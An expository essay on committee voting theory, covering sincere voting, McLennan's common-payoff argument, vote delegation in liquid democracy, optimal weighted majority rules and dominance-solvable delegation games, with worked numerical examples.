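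This advice depends on how the value of additional evidence declines. The theorem requires the ratio of each signal's value to the previous signal's value to rise as signals accumulate. Normally distributed signals meet this condition when the group would be indifferent between the options without evidence, as in the example. Signals that only indicate one option or the other, all with equal precision, never meet it. With even prior odds, the second, fourth and sixth such signals add nothing, for the same reason that a fourth voter adds nothing to a committee of three.

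In the basic model of voting, therefore, if one member has a signal, nobody else gains by acquiring a second one, even for free, so the committee can get stuck with a single informed member. Koriyama and Szentes report that Mukhopadhaya found numerical examples in 2003 in which large committees with signals of this kind do worse than small ones. Koriyama and Szentes's own result is more reassuring, but it suits committees whose members hold evidence of varying strength and can explain in discussion how strong it is, since a vote for A or B conveys only which option the evidence favors.

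### Paying a small committee to learn

Gersbach and colleagues look for a way to make committee members study harder. A population draws a committee at random, lets it alone decide by majority vote, and pays its members from contributions by everyone else. The payment can depend only on the margin of the vote. It cannot depend on which option was right, because that may become known too late or never, or on how much each member studied, because others cannot check that. It also does not depend on who voted for what, which protects the secret ballot.

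Suppose first that a member can become certain of the state, and that the last bit of precision has a finite marginal cost, which is 4.25 per unit in the example above. The population can then pay each member 4.25 if the vote is unanimous and nothing otherwise. If the other members know the state, they vote the same way, and no single vote can change the decision. But a member who studies less is more likely to break the unanimity, in which case no one is paid. Because the marginal cost rises with precision, a payment that justifies the last bit of study also justifies all the earlier bits. It is therefore an equilibrium for every member to learn the state with certainty, and in this equilibrium the committee is always right.

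In a population of 101 with a committee of three, the payments cost each outsider about 0.13. Compared with a vote by all 101 people without payments, the probability of a right decision rises by 36 percentage points, which is worth 0.36 to each person.

Gersbach and colleagues favour a committee of three in this case because every larger committee reaches the same certainty at a higher total cost of study. Larger committees can also be harder to motivate. With three members, the payment of 4.25 leaves full learning as the only equilibrium in which all members study equally. With five, there is a second such equilibrium, in which each member stops at a precision of about 0.74 and the majority is right only 89% of the time. A larger payment for unanimity removes this second equilibrium. A committee of one would have an even lower total cost, but its member would receive the unanimity payment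 regardless and so would not study any harder.

One assumption that limits what a real committee can expect from this scheme is that members can acquire perfect information. If they cannot, Gersbach and colleagues pay members whenever the margin exceeds one vote, and accuracy then tends to 1 only as the committee grows. The committee can remain a vanishing share of the population, but this is again a result about large committees and gives little assurance for a committee of five.

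The other is that members vote as their signals indicate and do not collude. Three colleagues who know one another could agree to vote for A without reading anything and collect the payment. Gersbach and colleagues have in mind anonymous members who cannot communicate, such as the jurors of Kleros, an online arbitration service that draws jurors at random and pays those who vote with the majority. A board of directors is much less suitable.

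The best committee size also depends on what the population can observe. An earlier version of *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) includes the case in which members can prove their costs and the whole population shares them equally. A lone member then has a strong incentive to study, because their vote always decides the outcome and they bear only a small share of the cost. With 21 people and a cost of 30x², one member is right 85% of the time, a committee of three 73% and a vote by all 21 people 69%. One member is the most accurate choice whenever cost is proportional to x^b with 1 < b ≤ 2. When b is greater than 2, a little study has a very low cost but the cost of further precision rises quickly, so a large committee can be more accurate than a single member if costs are high enough.

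## Why the option to delegate cannot lower the best outcome at any size

Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that sincere voting can fail to be an equilibrium even among people with the same aim. They concluded that nobody had yet explained why majorities of rational voters should decide better than individuals. An explanation followed in 1998, and the same reasoning shows that an option to delegate cannot make a committee's best equilibrium worse.

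### When sincere voting fails

The committee of three landlords in the housing-tax example is such a case. With the options labelled A and B, each member sees signal a with probability 0.9 in state a and 0.4 in state b, and the prior odds are even. An a signal multiplies the odds on state a by 2.25, but a split between two sincere colleagues multiplies them by 0.375. Together they bring the odds to 0.84, so a member with an a signal should vote for B.

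This is because a signals are common in both states, while b signals are rare in state a. One b signal divides the odds on state a by six, which outweighs two a signals. Someone who saw all three signals would choose A only if all three were a signals. The table compares this decision with what the committee can achieve by voting.

| How the committee decides | Correct in state a | Correct in state b | Overall |
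|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 90.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| All three vote sincerely | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Two vote sincerely and one always votes for B | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Pooled-information decision | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.25% |

Sincere voting still beats a lone member by six percentage points, but the committee does better if one member ignores their signal and always votes for B. No other pattern of single votes and abstentions beats 82.5%.

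Changing the voting rule would also help. If A needed all three votes to win, a member would be pivotal only when both of the others had seen signal a. A would then be the better choice if the member's own signal was a, and B if it was b, so sincere voting would be an equilibrium and would match the decision members would make by pooling their information. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, attribute the general result to Austen-Smith and Banks. When members share the same prior beliefs and the same view of how bad each error is, sincere voting is an equilibrium under a given threshold of votes exactly when that threshold makes the best use of sincere votes.

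Simple majority passes this test for an odd number of members whose signals are equally precise in both states, provided each member would follow the signal when deciding alone. Laslier and Weibull prove that if the precisions differ even slightly, sincere voting under simple majority stops being an equilibrium once the committee is large enough. With precisions of 0.7 in state a and 0.65 in state b, for example, sincere voting is an equilibrium in odd-sized committees of up to 17 members but not in larger ones. A tie among many voters is stronger evidence than a tie among a few, so in a large enough committee it outweighs a member's own signal.

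### Why the best voting pattern is an equilibrium

One way to defend Condorcet's conclusion is to find conditions that make sincere voting rational again. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Meirowitz and Acharya, 2015) does this by adding voters who receive no evidence, but its result requires a large electorate. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) offers a defence that does not require sincere voting and holds for electorates of any size.

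Suppose all members receive the same payoff, for example 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A strategy profile assigns a strategy to each member, and the best profile is the one with the highest expected payoff. If one member could gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs, the change would raise everyone's expected payoff, so the original profile would not have been the best. The best profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

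The proof requires only a common payoff and the existence of a best profile. It does not depend on the number of voters, the precision of their signals or whether the signals are independent. A best profile exists if each voter has finitely many strategies, because there are then finitely many profiles to compare. Randomising cannot improve on the best profile, since the payoff from a random mixture is an average of the payoffs from the profiles it mixes.

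Sincere voting is one of the available profiles, so the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting, even when sincere voting is not an equilibrium. In the example, some equilibrium is therefore correct at least 81% of the time, and the best one under direct voting is correct 82.5% of the time. If the error rate under sincere voting tends to zero as the electorate grows, as in Condorcet's limit result, so does the error rate in the best equilibrium.

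*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits the underlying idea to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on teams, which treats it as obvious. McLennan later applied it to Condorcet's theorem, where it answers the objection that rational people might not vote sincerely.

### A model of voting with delegation

Dhillon and colleagues add delegation to direct voting. After seeing a signal, each member can vote for A, vote for B, abstain or transfer the vote to any other member, which makes N + 2 possible actions in a committee of N. Everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody sees the others' choices before deciding.

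Transfers are transitive. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla has three votes and must cast them all the same way. If she abstains, all three votes are lost. If Carla instead delegates to Ann, the three form a cycle, and in the model their votes count as abstentions.

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) gives theoretical reasons why rational voters might form a cycle when they choose default delegates. Cycles can even be useful in the model studied here. In the example with three members, suppose one member votes sincerely, while the other two vote for B after a b signal and delegate to each other after an a signal. If both see signal a, their votes cancel out in a cycle and the sincere member decides. If only one of them sees signal b, that member casts two votes for B, and B wins. Option A therefore wins only if all three signals favour it, so the committee reaches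 the full 83.25%, which direct voting could not achieve.

Dhillon and colleagues also compare voting with delegation to representative democracy, in which members can delegate only to people on a fixed list. The list always includes one representative who votes for A and another who votes for B, and it may include some committee members. A member who is not on the list can still support either option by delegating to the representative who votes for it. If the list includes the whole committee, the system is equivalent to direct voting.

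### The argument when members know one another

Dhillon and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, in committees where everyone knows everyone else's aims and precision, the best equilibrium under voting with delegation is at least as good as the best under direct voting or representative democracy.

A partisan of A can affect the result only when their vote is pivotal, and in that case they want A to win. Voting for A is therefore never worse for them than abstaining, delegating or voting for B, and it is sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to partisans of B. If we rule out dominated strategies, partisans vote for their preferred option whether or not delegation is allowed. If one camp's lead over the other exceeds the number of truth-seeking members, that camp wins under every system.

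In the remaining cases, the partisans' votes give one option a fixed lead, and only the truth-seeking members have a real choice. These members share the same payoff, which is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is not. Each has finitely many strategies, so a best profile exists. If that profile includes a dominated strategy, the member using it can switch to a strategy that dominates it without lowering the shared payoff. By McLennan's argument, the resulting profile is an equilibrium.

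Members who are allowed to delegate can still choose not to, so every profile available under direct voting remains available. The best profile with delegation is therefore at least as good as the best under direct voting. It is also at least as good as the best under representative democracy, because members who can delegate to anyone can choose to delegate only to people on a list.

The best pattern under direct voting may stop being an equilibrium when delegation becomes possible, because some member may now gain by delegating their vote. But with common payoffs, a change that benefits this member benefits all the truth-seeking members. If they keep making such changes one at a time, accuracy rises at each step, and the process must end because there are only finitely many patterns. It ends in an equilibrium at least as accurate as the original pattern.

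This argument does not use Dhillon and colleagues' assumption that each signal is equally precise in both states. It also doesn't depend on how cycles are treated or on whether transfers are transitive. Dhillon and colleagues note that other rules on these points could change the set of equilibria without affecting the comparison between the best ones.

### The argument when aims and competence are private

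Members of a real committee may not know who is well informed or who has a stake in the result. In the second version of the model, each member's aims and precision are private. The others know only how likely each possibility is, and these probabilities can differ between members. A truth-seeking member might delegate to a partisan by mistake, so the option to delegate is less obviously harmless.

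In this version, members choose a strategy before they learn their own aims and precision. The strategy specifies an action for each signal and each type of voter the member might be. This creates two difficulties for McLennan's argument. Members no longer have common payoffs, since any of them may turn out to be a partisan. And because precision can take any value from 0.5 to 1, each member has infinitely many strategies, so a best profile might not exist.

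Dhillon and colleagues restore common payoffs by constructing an auxiliary game in which a member who turns out to be a partisan of A can only vote for A, but receives the same payoff as a truth-seeking member. The payoff does not affect the behaviour of the partisan, who has only one possible action. Everybody now has the same payoff, and the equilibria of the auxiliary game correspond to the undominated equilibria of the original one.

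The second difficulty requires a closer look at how a truth-seeking member's best action depends on precision. With even prior odds, the expected payoff to a member with precision q and signal a is

q × P(A wins in state a) + (1 − q) × P(B wins in state b).

Both probabilities depend on the member's action and the other members' plans, but not on q. The payoff from each action is therefore a straight line in q, and the best action at any precision is the one whose line is highest. As q rises, the best action can change, but it never changes back to an earlier one, because two different straight lines cross at most once.

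A member therefore always has a best response that divides the range of precision into intervals and uses one action in each. This is called a threshold strategy. For example, a member might abstain when their precision is below 0.6 and vote sincerely when it is higher.

A finite list of cut-off points and an order of actions specify such a strategy. When precision has a continuous distribution, moving the cut-off points slightly changes the probability of a correct decision only slightly. Dhillon and colleagues use this continuity to prove that some profile of threshold strategies has the highest accuracy. By McLennan's argument, no member can gain by switching from this profile to another threshold strategy. A more complicated plan would not help either, since some threshold strategy is always among the best responses.

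When delegation is allowed, members can still choose plans that never involve it, so the best equilibrium cannot be worse than without delegation. This is Theorem 1 of Dhillon and colleagues, and like Proposition 1, it applies to a committee of any size. The theorem holds even though a member might delegate to a partisan, because members can choose a plan that avoids delegation whenever that risk is too high.

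### Limits of the guarantee

Both results are weak inequalities, so delegation may bring no benefit. For example, three equal members with a precision of 0.6 in both states already reach the pooled-information decision by sincere voting, and no transfer of votes can raise their accuracy above 64.8%. Whether delegation brings a strict gain depends on how evidence is distributed among the members.

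The guarantee also applies to changes other than delegation. Ahn and Oliveros (2016), in *Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values*, use McLennan's theorem to compare plurality rule with approval voting in elections with three candidates. Under plurality rule, each voter supports one candidate, while approval voting lets a voter support one or two. Every plurality ballot is also a valid approval ballot, so the best equilibrium under approval voting is at least as good as the best under plurality rule. The same argument covers almost any added option, provided voters can ignore it and have common payoffs. Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 therefore give no reason to prefer delegation to other additions to the ballot.

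Common payoffs require more than agreement on the right decision in each state, because members can still disagree about which error is worse. Laslier and Weibull describe a jury of three whose signals are correct with probability 0.8 if the defendant is innocent and 0.7 if the defendant is guilty. Two jurors consider both errors equally bad, while the third thinks that acquitting a guilty person is 2.05 times as bad as convicting an innocent one. Majority rule makes the best use of sincere votes for this jury as a whole. But when the third juror has a signal of innocence and the other two disagree, the odds of innocence are 2.03 to one, below the 2.05 to one that juror needs to acquit. The third juror therefore votes to convict, so sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

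Differences in preferences can make the option to delegate harmful. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) studies investment funds that let investors either delegate their votes to the fund manager or cast them directly, as BlackRock began to do in 2021. If all investors have the same interests and information is free, giving them this choice is at least as good as making everyone delegate or making everyone vote. But investors may also weigh a proposal's effect on profits against their personal views about it, for example on environmental grounds.

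An investor's choice to delegate then affects the result only when the vote is otherwise close, which requires that the investors who vote directly oppose the manager's large block of votes on balance. Delegating shifts the result towards the manager and against most of these investors, but the delegating investor ignores their loss. Malenko and Malenko find that if enough investors hold extreme views, the option to delegate can leave investors as a group worse off than if everyone had to vote directly. Partisans do not cause this problem in the model of Dhillon and colleagues, because they never delegate and the comparison concerns only how often the correct option wins.

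The common-payoff assumption also fails when information takes money or effort to acquire, even among people with the same preferences, because each person must fund or do his or her own research. In Malenko and Malenko's model, a manager who receives fewer votes from investors has less reason to study a proposal, and a less informed manager attracts fewer votes. The investors can end up in an equilibrium where nobody delegates and the manager learns nothing, although they would be better off if they all delegated.

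Even with common payoffs, the results compare only the best equilibrium under each system, and delegation also creates new bad equilibria. In a group of 101 truth-seeking members, each with a precision of 0.6, 100 might delegate to the remaining member, who votes sincerely. No single member can change the result by taking back their vote, so this is an equilibrium. The group's decision is then correct 60% of the time, compared with about 98% when everyone votes sincerely. Dhillon and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium can persist no matter how large the group becomes.

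Finding the best equilibrium can be difficult too. A committee of five has 59,049 profiles of nonrandom strategies under direct voting and about 282 million with delegation. A committee of nine has more than five billion billion with delegation. Emmons and colleagues note that searching for the best profile is infeasible in all but the smallest games, and McLennan's proof gives no method for finding it.

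Members may also be unlikely to think of the best profile. For the committee with one expert of precision 0.8 and four nonexperts of precision 0.6, Dhillon and colleagues find a best equilibrium in which the committee is correct 80.27% of the time, compared with 80% under direct voting. The expert votes sincerely. Two nonexperts vote for A after an a signal and delegate to each other after a b signal. The other two delegate to the expert after an a signal and vote for B after a b signal. The members would have to agree on these roles in advance to gain about a quarter of a percentage point.

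Direct voting can require similar coordination, as when one of three identical members must always vote for B. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues show in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* that many majority votes have no equilibrium in which people with the same preferences all follow the same nonrandom strategy. They doubt that real voters could calculate the more complicated equilibria or settle on the same one. Experiments give similar reason for caution about delegation. In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) found that participants delegated too often and did worse than under simple majority voting.

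## Matching votes to knowledge with a few spare votes

The best equilibrium with delegation is usually hard to find, but it has a simple form in a committee where some truth-seeking members have no evidence. These uninformed members lose nothing by giving their votes away, so the committee can use those votes to give better-informed members more weight. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each member should have.

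### How much each vote should count

With even prior odds and independent signals, each signal multiplies the odds on the state it points to by q/(1 − q). The log odds on state a are therefore the sum of log(q/(1 − q)) over all members who saw signal a, minus the same sum over all members who saw signal b. Someone who saw every signal would choose A if this difference was positive and B if it was negative.

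Suppose that everyone votes sincerely, but each vote counts as log(q/(1 − q)) votes. Option A's lead in the weighted count is then exactly the log odds on state a, so weighted voting gives the pooled-information decision for every combination of signals.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied this problem for groups such as the three department heads of a firm, who share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, found the same weights independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. Researchers in statistics and machine learning call the rule naive Bayes (*Consistency of weighted majority votes*, 2013).

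With natural logarithms, the optimal weight is 0 for a precision of 0.5, 0.41 for 0.6, 0.85 for 0.7, 1.39 for 0.8 and 2.20 for 0.9. It grows without limit as precision approaches 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any result. An expert of precision 0.8 should have about 3.4 times the weight of a nonexpert of precision 0.6.

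A member's optimal weight depends only on that member's own precision, a result that Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) call counterintuitive in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. The member's influence also depends on the colleagues' precisions. In a group with precisions 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, the best member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest member's precision rises to 0.65, the best member's weight stays the same, but the other two together now outweigh it, and simple majority becomes optimal.

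Uneven prior odds add a constant to the count. For example, odds of 1.5 to one in favour of A have the same effect as a permanent vote for A with the weight of a member who is right 60% of the time.

The formula fails if signals are not independent. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of three in which exactly one member is sure to be wrong, so a unanimous vote is always mistaken. The formula also requires each member's signal to have the same strength every time. If a member's evidence is sometimes conclusive and sometimes weak, no fixed weight suits both cases. Danziger derives the conditions under which the optimal rule matches a familiar voting procedure such as weighted majority, and finds them very strict.

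### Unequal weights from equal votes

A committee could write unequal weights into its rules, but Dhillon and colleagues note that members may find this objectionable or hard to carry out. Delegation lets members start with one vote each and create the weights themselves. A member who delegates, however, no longer votes on their own signal. When uninformed members delegate, the committee loses no information, because their signals are worthless.

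Some uninformed members can vote to offset a lead among the partisans, as they can under direct voting. Others can delegate to experts so that the experts' votes come close to the optimal ratios, whereas direct voting gives no expert more than one vote. Any remaining uninformed members abstain.

Proposition 2 of Dhillon and colleagues states what this achieves. It assumes even prior odds, n_A partisans of A, n_B partisans of B with n_A ≥ n_B, a fixed set of experts whose precisions may differ, and n_U uninformed truth-seeking members. "Expert" here means anyone with a precision above 0.5. Everyone knows everyone else's aims and precision. There is then a number n\* such that, whenever n_U exceeds n\*, the best equilibrium has these properties:

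- n_A − n_B uninformed members vote for B whatever their signals.
- Each of the other uninformed members either always abstains or always delegates to the same expert.
- The result is the pooled-information decision with probability 1.
- As n_U grows without limit, the ratio of votes held by any two experts approaches the ratio of their optimal weights.

The third property holds for a finite committee once it has enough uninformed members, and adding more of them does not make its decisions more accurate. Only the last property is a limit result, and it concerns how the votes are distributed, not how good the decision is.

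### Why the number of spare votes is finite

The optimal weights are usually irrational numbers, so whole votes cannot match their ratios exactly. They don't need to, because a voting rule depends only on which groups of members can outvote the rest. Different weights can give the same winning groups, and so the same decision every time.

Dhillon and colleagues prove that whole-number weights suffice. They multiply all the optimal weights by a large number k and round each result down. With E experts, rounding changes the margin between two sides by at most E votes, while the margin grows in proportion to k. A fixed group can split in only finitely many ways, so some k is large enough that rounding never reverses the outcome. If the evidence on the two sides balances exactly, either choice is equally good. The uninformed members then only have to give the experts the extra votes these weights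 require.

There are few possible rules for a small group of experts. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1983) lists three relevant rules for four members and seven for five. *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts*, by Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush, describes these seven weighted majority rules as the complete set of potentially optimal rules for panels of up to five.

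Four of the seven rules need no uninformed members: the best expert decides alone, the best three have one vote each, all five have one vote each, or the best expert has two votes and the next three have one each. Under the last of these, the fifth expert's signal never affects the pooled-information decision, so that expert can supply the best expert's second vote. The table shows the other three rules.

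| Votes held by the five experts | Precisions for which this is optimal | Uninformed delegators that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.69, 0.6, 0.6 | 4 |

With up to five experts and even prior odds, four spare votes are therefore always enough, plus one more for each vote in the partisans' lead. The second row shows the committee of one expert and four nonexperts that came within half a percentage point of the pooled-information decision under direct voting. If two uninformed members join and delegate to the expert, the committee matches that decision's accuracy of 80.5%.

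Shapley and Grofman use the precisions in the first row to show how much weights can matter. Simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either member with precision 0.9 alone. With optimal weights, the two best members decide whenever they agree, the other three decide when those two disagree, and the group is right 92.7% of the time.

Without uninformed members, this group is slightly less accurate when it delegates whole votes than it could be if members divided them. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi find that the group does best with whole-vote delegation when one 0.6 member delegates to a 0.9 member, which gives 91.8% accuracy. They show that the group could reach 92.7% if members could divide a vote among several people, including themselves. Each 0.6 member would keep about 36% of a vote and split the rest between the two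 best members.

### Four experts and one spare vote

Dhillon and colleagues illustrate their proposition with four experts of precision 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, whose optimal weights are 1.39, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Dividing each weight by the smallest and rounding down gives 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes. The total is seven votes, three more than the experts' own four, so they conclude that three uninformed members are enough.

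One uninformed member is enough: if that member delegates to the 0.8 expert, the experts hold 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the winners are the same. The table shows every split in which the 0.8 expert has at most one ally. With two or three allies, the 0.8 expert's side wins under either set of votes, as it should.

| Ally of the 0.8 expert | Optimal weights, for and against | With 3, 2, 1, 1 votes | With 2, 1, 1, 1 votes |
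|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 to 1.87 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| The 0.6 expert | 1.79 to 1.47 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
| The 0.65 expert | 2.01 to 1.25 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
| The 0.7 expert | 2.23 to 1.02 | 5 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

The general proof uses a much stricter condition than this example needs. It requires every margin to be larger than four votes, which here means multiplying the weights by about 12.3. The experts then have 17, 10, 7 and 4 votes, which requires 34 uninformed delegators.

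The example also shows that efficient equilibria need not approach the optimal ratios. If the committee had a thousand uninformed members, one could delegate to the 0.8 expert while the other 999 abstained, and the decision would still be the best possible. The 0.8 expert would then have twice as many votes as the 0.7 expert, although the optimal ratio is about 1.64. The convergence in Proposition 2 holds for the equilibria that Dhillon and colleagues construct in their proof, but other equilibria are equally efficient without converging to the optimal ratios.

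If the expert with accuracy 0.8 has 2 votes and the other three experts have 1 each, the decision is correct when the first expert and at least one other are right, or when the first is wrong and the other three are right. The probability of this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.65 × 0.6) = 0.821, which is higher than for the alternatives.

| How the committee decides | Correct |
|---|---|
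| Uninformed member delegates to the 0.8 expert, all four experts vote | 82.1% |
| Only the best three experts vote | 80.7% |
| The 0.8 expert decides alone | 80.0% |
| All four experts vote, a coin settles ties | 77.0% |

According to Dhillon and colleagues, direct voting does best here when the 0.6 expert and the uninformed abstain, so delegation improves the best equilibrium by 1.4 percentage points. The gain over a plain vote by all four experts is 5.1 points and comes entirely from ties. The four split evenly 28% of the time. A coin toss then picks the right side half the time, whereas the side with the 0.8 expert is right 68% of the time. A rule that gave this expert the casting vote in a tie would have exactly the same effect as the delegated vote, because the gain comes from the expert's extra weight, which either method provides.

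The same method works when there are partisans. Suppose two partisans of A, one partisan of B and a second uninformed member join the committee. The second uninformed member always votes for B, so the four new votes split evenly. The experts' five votes then decide the outcome, and the nine-member committee is still correct 82.1% of the time.

### Knowing whom to trust

The benefit depends on the uninformed member knowing which expert is best. Accuracy is 77.4% if the spare vote goes to the 0.7 expert, 75.2% if it goes to the 0.65 expert and 73.3% if it goes to the 0.6 expert. If the uninformed member chooses an expert at random, accuracy averages 77.0%, the same as if the member voted by coin toss, so the whole 5.1-point gain comes from knowing who is most competent.

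The uninformed member has to recognise the best expert but needs only a rough idea of that expert's precision. If the other three experts' precisions stay the same, giving the best expert two votes and the others one each is optimal as long as the best expert's precision is between about 0.74 and 0.87.

A committee that decides many similar questions could estimate its members' precisions from experience. Grofman and colleagues report a method that works even if nobody learns which decisions were right. If the majority of the other members is right with probability P, where P is above one half, a member with precision q agrees with that majority with probability qP + (1 − q)(1 − P). This exceeds one half by 2(q − ½)(P − ½), so more competent members agree with the majority more often. For precisions between about 0.55 and 0.76, the excess is also roughly proportional to the optimal weight.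 The method needs a long record and independent errors, so it is little help to a panel that meets once.

Dhillon and colleagues point out that the equilibrium remains efficient even if the members who supply the spare votes have slightly informative signals, because such weak evidence would not change the best decision. In the example with one delegator, the closest contest pits the 0.8 and 0.6 experts against the 0.7 and 0.65 experts, and the evidence favours the first pair by odds of about 1.38 to one. A fifth member's signal can reverse that only if its precision is above 0.58. Below that level, the fifth member can delegate to the 0.8 expert without loss to the committee.

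## Reaching the efficient outcome without agreeing on roles

The members of a committee can know who the expert is, want the right answer and still be stuck with a poor way of voting. Suppose three truth-seeking members have precisions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with even prior odds. If they all vote sincerely, the majority is right when the expert and at least one nonexpert are right, or when only the two nonexperts are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792. The expert alone would be right 90% of the time, and someone who saw all three signals could do no better, because the expert's signal multiplies the odds by 9 and the nonexperts' signals together multiply them by at most 2.25.

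Under direct voting, neither nonexpert can raise the committee's accuracy alone. If one abstains, the other two members tie whenever they disagree, and accuracy falls to 0.75. Accuracy also falls to 0.75 if one nonexpert always votes for the same option. Sincere voting is therefore an equilibrium, and the committee reaches 0.9 only if both nonexperts change their votes together. They can both abstain, or one can always vote for A and the other always for B, so that their votes cancel.

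With delegation, one nonexpert can bring about the efficient outcome alone. Delegating to the expert gives the expert two of the three votes, and accuracy rises to 0.9 whatever the other nonexpert does, so sincere voting by all three is no longer an equilibrium. The delegator has to know who the expert is, since giving the vote to a randomly chosen colleague would lower accuracy to 0.75.

The same contrast appears in a larger committee. Suppose one expert of precision 0.95 and six nonexperts of precision 0.6 all start by voting sincerely, and the nonexperts then give up their votes one at a time.

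| Nonexperts who stop voting | Accuracy if they abstain | Accuracy if they delegate to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Even if five of the six nonexperts abstain, the committee can be less accurate than it was before any of them did. But each of the first three delegations improves accuracy by itself, so the nonexperts do not have to act together.

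### Nine voters, four of them partisans

Partisans make direct voting harder to coordinate. Dhillon and colleagues give an example with three partisans of A, one partisan of B, one expert who knows the state with certainty, and four nonexperts. The partisans give A a two-vote lead. For the expert to decide the result in both states, the nonexperts must give B exactly two more votes than they give A. Two of them can vote for B while the other two abstain, or three can vote for B while one votes for A.

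Either way, the four nonexperts have to act differently from one another, even though they are in the same position. If all four abstain, A wins 3–2 in state b. If all four vote for B, B wins 5–4 in state a. When each nonexpert ignores their signal and either votes for A, votes for B or abstains, there are 81 possible combinations, and only ten give the efficient outcome.

The nonexperts could also use their signals. If their precision is 0.6, the best nonrandom plan that all four can share is to vote for B after a b signal and abstain after an a signal. The committee is then right 89.8% of the time, but it would always be right if the members divided the roles correctly.

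With delegation, the four nonexperts can all do the same thing, delegate to the expert, and get the right result. The expert then casts five votes, and the correct option wins 8–1 in state a and 6–3 in state b. If one nonexpert mistakenly votes for A instead of delegating, B still wins 5–4 in state b. Under direct voting, the same mistake by someone who should have abstained produces a tie in state b.

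The nonexperts also need to know less about the partisans when they delegate. Under direct voting they have to cancel the partisans' lead exactly, so if A had a fourth partisan, they would need a third net vote for B. If they delegate, they can ignore the extra partisan, because B would still win 6–4 in state b.

### Deleting dominated strategies in two rounds

Delegation does not remove every bad Nash equilibrium from this committee. If all four nonexperts always vote for A, A wins 7–2 in state b. A nonexpert who delegated to the expert would only narrow A's win to 6–3, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Eliminating dominated strategies once does not rule out this equilibrium either.

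Dhillon and colleagues therefore eliminate dominated strategies repeatedly. Once members can assume that no colleague will use a dominated strategy, further strategies may become dominated. A game is dominance solvable if repeating this process leaves only one outcome. Dhillon and Lockwood's *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?* applies the same process to elections with more than two alternatives. Whether only one outcome remains in those elections depends on how many voters agree about which alternative is worst.

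In the first round, the partisans and the expert each discard all but one strategy. Each partisan votes for their own option, as under direct voting. The expert votes for the correct option, which never does harm and decides the result when the other eight members split evenly. The nonexperts still have many strategies left, because they cannot yet rule out that the expert will vote for the wrong option, in which case delegating would be a mistake.

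In the second round, the nonexperts know how the expert will vote. A vote delegated to the expert always goes to the correct option, so delegating can never do harm. Every other strategy can, as two situations show:

- The other three nonexperts all vote for B. The count in state a is then 4–4 without the last nonexpert. Delegating makes A win, abstaining leaves a tie and voting for B makes B win. In state b, B wins in any case.
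- One of the other nonexperts votes for B and two abstain. The count in state b is then 3–3. Delegating makes B win, abstaining leaves a tie and voting for A makes A win. In state a, A wins in any case.

Voting on one's own signal is also worse than delegating in these situations, because the signal is sometimes wrong. Each nonexpert's only remaining strategy is to delegate to the expert, and the correct option is certain to win.

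Without delegation, the good and bad equilibria all remain after the second round. Voting for A is the only best reply in the first situation, voting for B is the only best reply in the second, and abstaining is the only best reply if two of the others vote for B and one abstains. So none of these three strategies is dominated.

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, show that deleting weakly dominated strategies in a different order can change the result, and they identify a class of games in which it cannot. Dhillon and colleagues argue that the order does not matter in their game because each voter strictly prefers one outcome to the other.

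To follow this reasoning, a nonexpert has to trust that the expert will vote for the option the expert knows is right, but does not have to predict what the other nonexperts will do.

### The general results

In Proposition 5, Dhillon and colleagues extend the example to other committees. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of partisans, n_e the number of experts who know the state with certainty, and n_U the number of other truth-seeking members, who may have some evidence. All members know one another's aims and precision. The game with delegation is dominance solvable, and the correct option wins, if

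- n_e ≥ 1,
- n_U ≥ n_e + |n_A − n_B| + 1, and
- the experts and the larger partisan camp together make up no more than half the committee.

The second condition ensures that there are enough nonexperts for situations like the two above to arise. It also implies the third. The committee of nine just meets the second condition, with the required 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 nonexperts. Without partisans, one expert and two nonexperts are enough. Dhillon and colleagues emphasise that, unlike much of the literature, they do not need to assume a large election. Extra members could not improve the decision, because it is already certain to be correct.

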